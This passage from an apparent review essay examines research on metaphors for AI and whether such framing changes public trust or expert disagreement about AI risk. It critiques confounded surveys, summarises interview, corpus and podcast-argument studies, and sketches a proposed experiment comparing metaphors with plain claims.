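But the metaphor may not have caused the attitude. Somebody who already distrusts AI will naturally choose an unflattering comparison. A third factor, such as occupation, could also cause both. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people are illustrators who rate their trust in AI at 3 out of 10, and that the other 900 rate theirs at 6. If 20 of the illustrators and 9 of the others call AI a thief, the people who chose "thief" will have an average trust of about 3.9, compared with 5.8 for everyone else, even though the word changed nobody's mind. The survey's analysis didn't control for occupation, so it couldn't rule this out.

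The order of the questions may also have affected the ratings, because everyone supplied a metaphor before rating their trust. Thinking of a thief, for example, may have lowered the rating. Asking half of them about trust first would have shown whether it did. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that their data can't establish cause. Researchers would have to assign the metaphors at random to do that.

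### Interviews and lists of frames

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people talk about AI but did not test whether the talk persuades anyone. They used software to sort millions of newspaper articles and social media posts into topics, then discussed the topics with AI professionals in 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three recurring disputes: whether people design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge as developers add computing power, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow down or speed up its development.

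According to Anthis and colleagues, people in the field use ready-made frames partly to cope with having to keep up with the news, explain their work to their families and decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. This suggests that a metaphor can stay in use even if it persuades nobody, because it saves its user the trouble of explaining. But the interviews were with professionals and ended in 2023, and the study was designed to build a theory rather than test one.

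*Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) offers a standard list of 49 frames so that researchers, who often invent their own categories for each text, can compare their findings. Stone grouped 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a general database, and checked the groups against 82 studies of metaphor in politics. But the list comes mostly from language about subjects other than AI, so it can't show which frames dominate the AI debate.

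Stone also cites the 2013 crime study as part of the evidence that metaphors can overcome fixed biases in politically divided communities, but that experiment was about an imaginary city, so it supports the claim only weakly.

Some of the framing may come from ordinary grammar. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) observe that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as a speaker. They suggest that such verbs could strengthen the habit of treating AI as human, though they doubt that grammar is its cause.

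### Experiments on words for AI

A few experiments have varied the term used for AI itself. In two studies with about 1,000 people altogether, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) described the same kinds of decision-making system as "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm" or a "computer program", among other terms. The term affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. This gives some reason to think the White House's change from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" could influence opinion, though Langer and colleagues didn't test the second term.

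Other researchers have introduced a chatbot to its users with metaphors such as "toddler" or "trained professional" to see how warm and competent it would seem. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which people preferred agents described as less competent. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers in Hoes and Gilardi's study more worried about catastrophe, but the headlines differed in their claims as well as their wording.

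None of these experiments compared a metaphor for the danger of superintelligence with a plain statement of the same claim. An experiment that did so might pair them like this:

| Metaphor | The same claim without it |
|---|---|
| AI developers are in an arms race | Each developer expects the others to build more powerful systems as fast as they can |
| AI is the new nuclear weapon | AI could kill a very large number of people |
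| Superintelligence would be a god | Nobody would be able to control a superintelligence |
| AI is a tool | AI does what its users tell it to do |

Each reader would see the same page of facts, opening with one of the eight sentences. They would then estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century and say whether they supported licences for powerful AI, a treaty, or faster development. The researchers would ask again a week later, because an effect that fades by then wouldn't matter much for policy.

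If the metaphor and a literal statement of the same claim moved opinion equally, people would be responding to the claim, and critics would do better to dispute it than the wording. If the metaphor had a larger effect, the wording itself would have persuaded people. The experiment could also test Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's warning about talk of an AI race by asking readers how likely they think a rival is to hold back.

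An experiment with eight groups would need about 12,500 people, or 1,560 in each group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 55 per cent support. Cheng and colleagues recruited about that many. Detecting an effect as big as the one in the first crime experiment would take only a little over 100 people in each group.

### What opponents actually disagree about

Even if a metaphor doesn't change the public's views, it could still lead experts to argue about the comparison instead of the risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Why They Disagree*. They used three language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises, including unstated ones, and labelled each premise by type.

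They compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The models classified 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs as incompatible. They then looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled all the others.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
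| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | About 5.5% | About 4% |

Opponents differ over a factual premise in about a fifth of root disagreements, and much more often over causes or predictions. A separate project that brought opposing experts together for months reached a similar conclusion.

Koçak and colleagues didn't count analogies separately, so how often the disagreements were about an analogy is unknown. The models put analogies under several other types. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence for ever to building a perpetual motion machine, and the models labelled this a definition. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning who thinks the risks are manageable, points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Whether that history applies to a disaster nobody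 recovers from is a dispute about an analogy, but the models labelled it a dispute about fact. In the debate about jobs, the models mostly treated the question of whether AI resembles earlier machines as a forecast.

The percentages also warrant some caution. Podcast guests aren't a sample of experts, and the 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so each conclusion appears in dozens of comparisons. The main pattern remained after accounting for this overlap. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, but language models did nearly all the rest of the work.

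The same method could count disputes over analogies. It already uses models to test whether a disagreement would disappear if the speakers settled one of the issues at its root, and it could also test whether the disagreement would disappear if both speakers dropped their comparisons. LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement probably wouldn't. Without the comparison to a perpetual motion machine, Yampolskiy would still say that permanent safety requires enormously complex software with no bugs for a century or more, and that people get no second chance. LeCun would still expect AI to improve slowly enough for people to fix its faults along the way.
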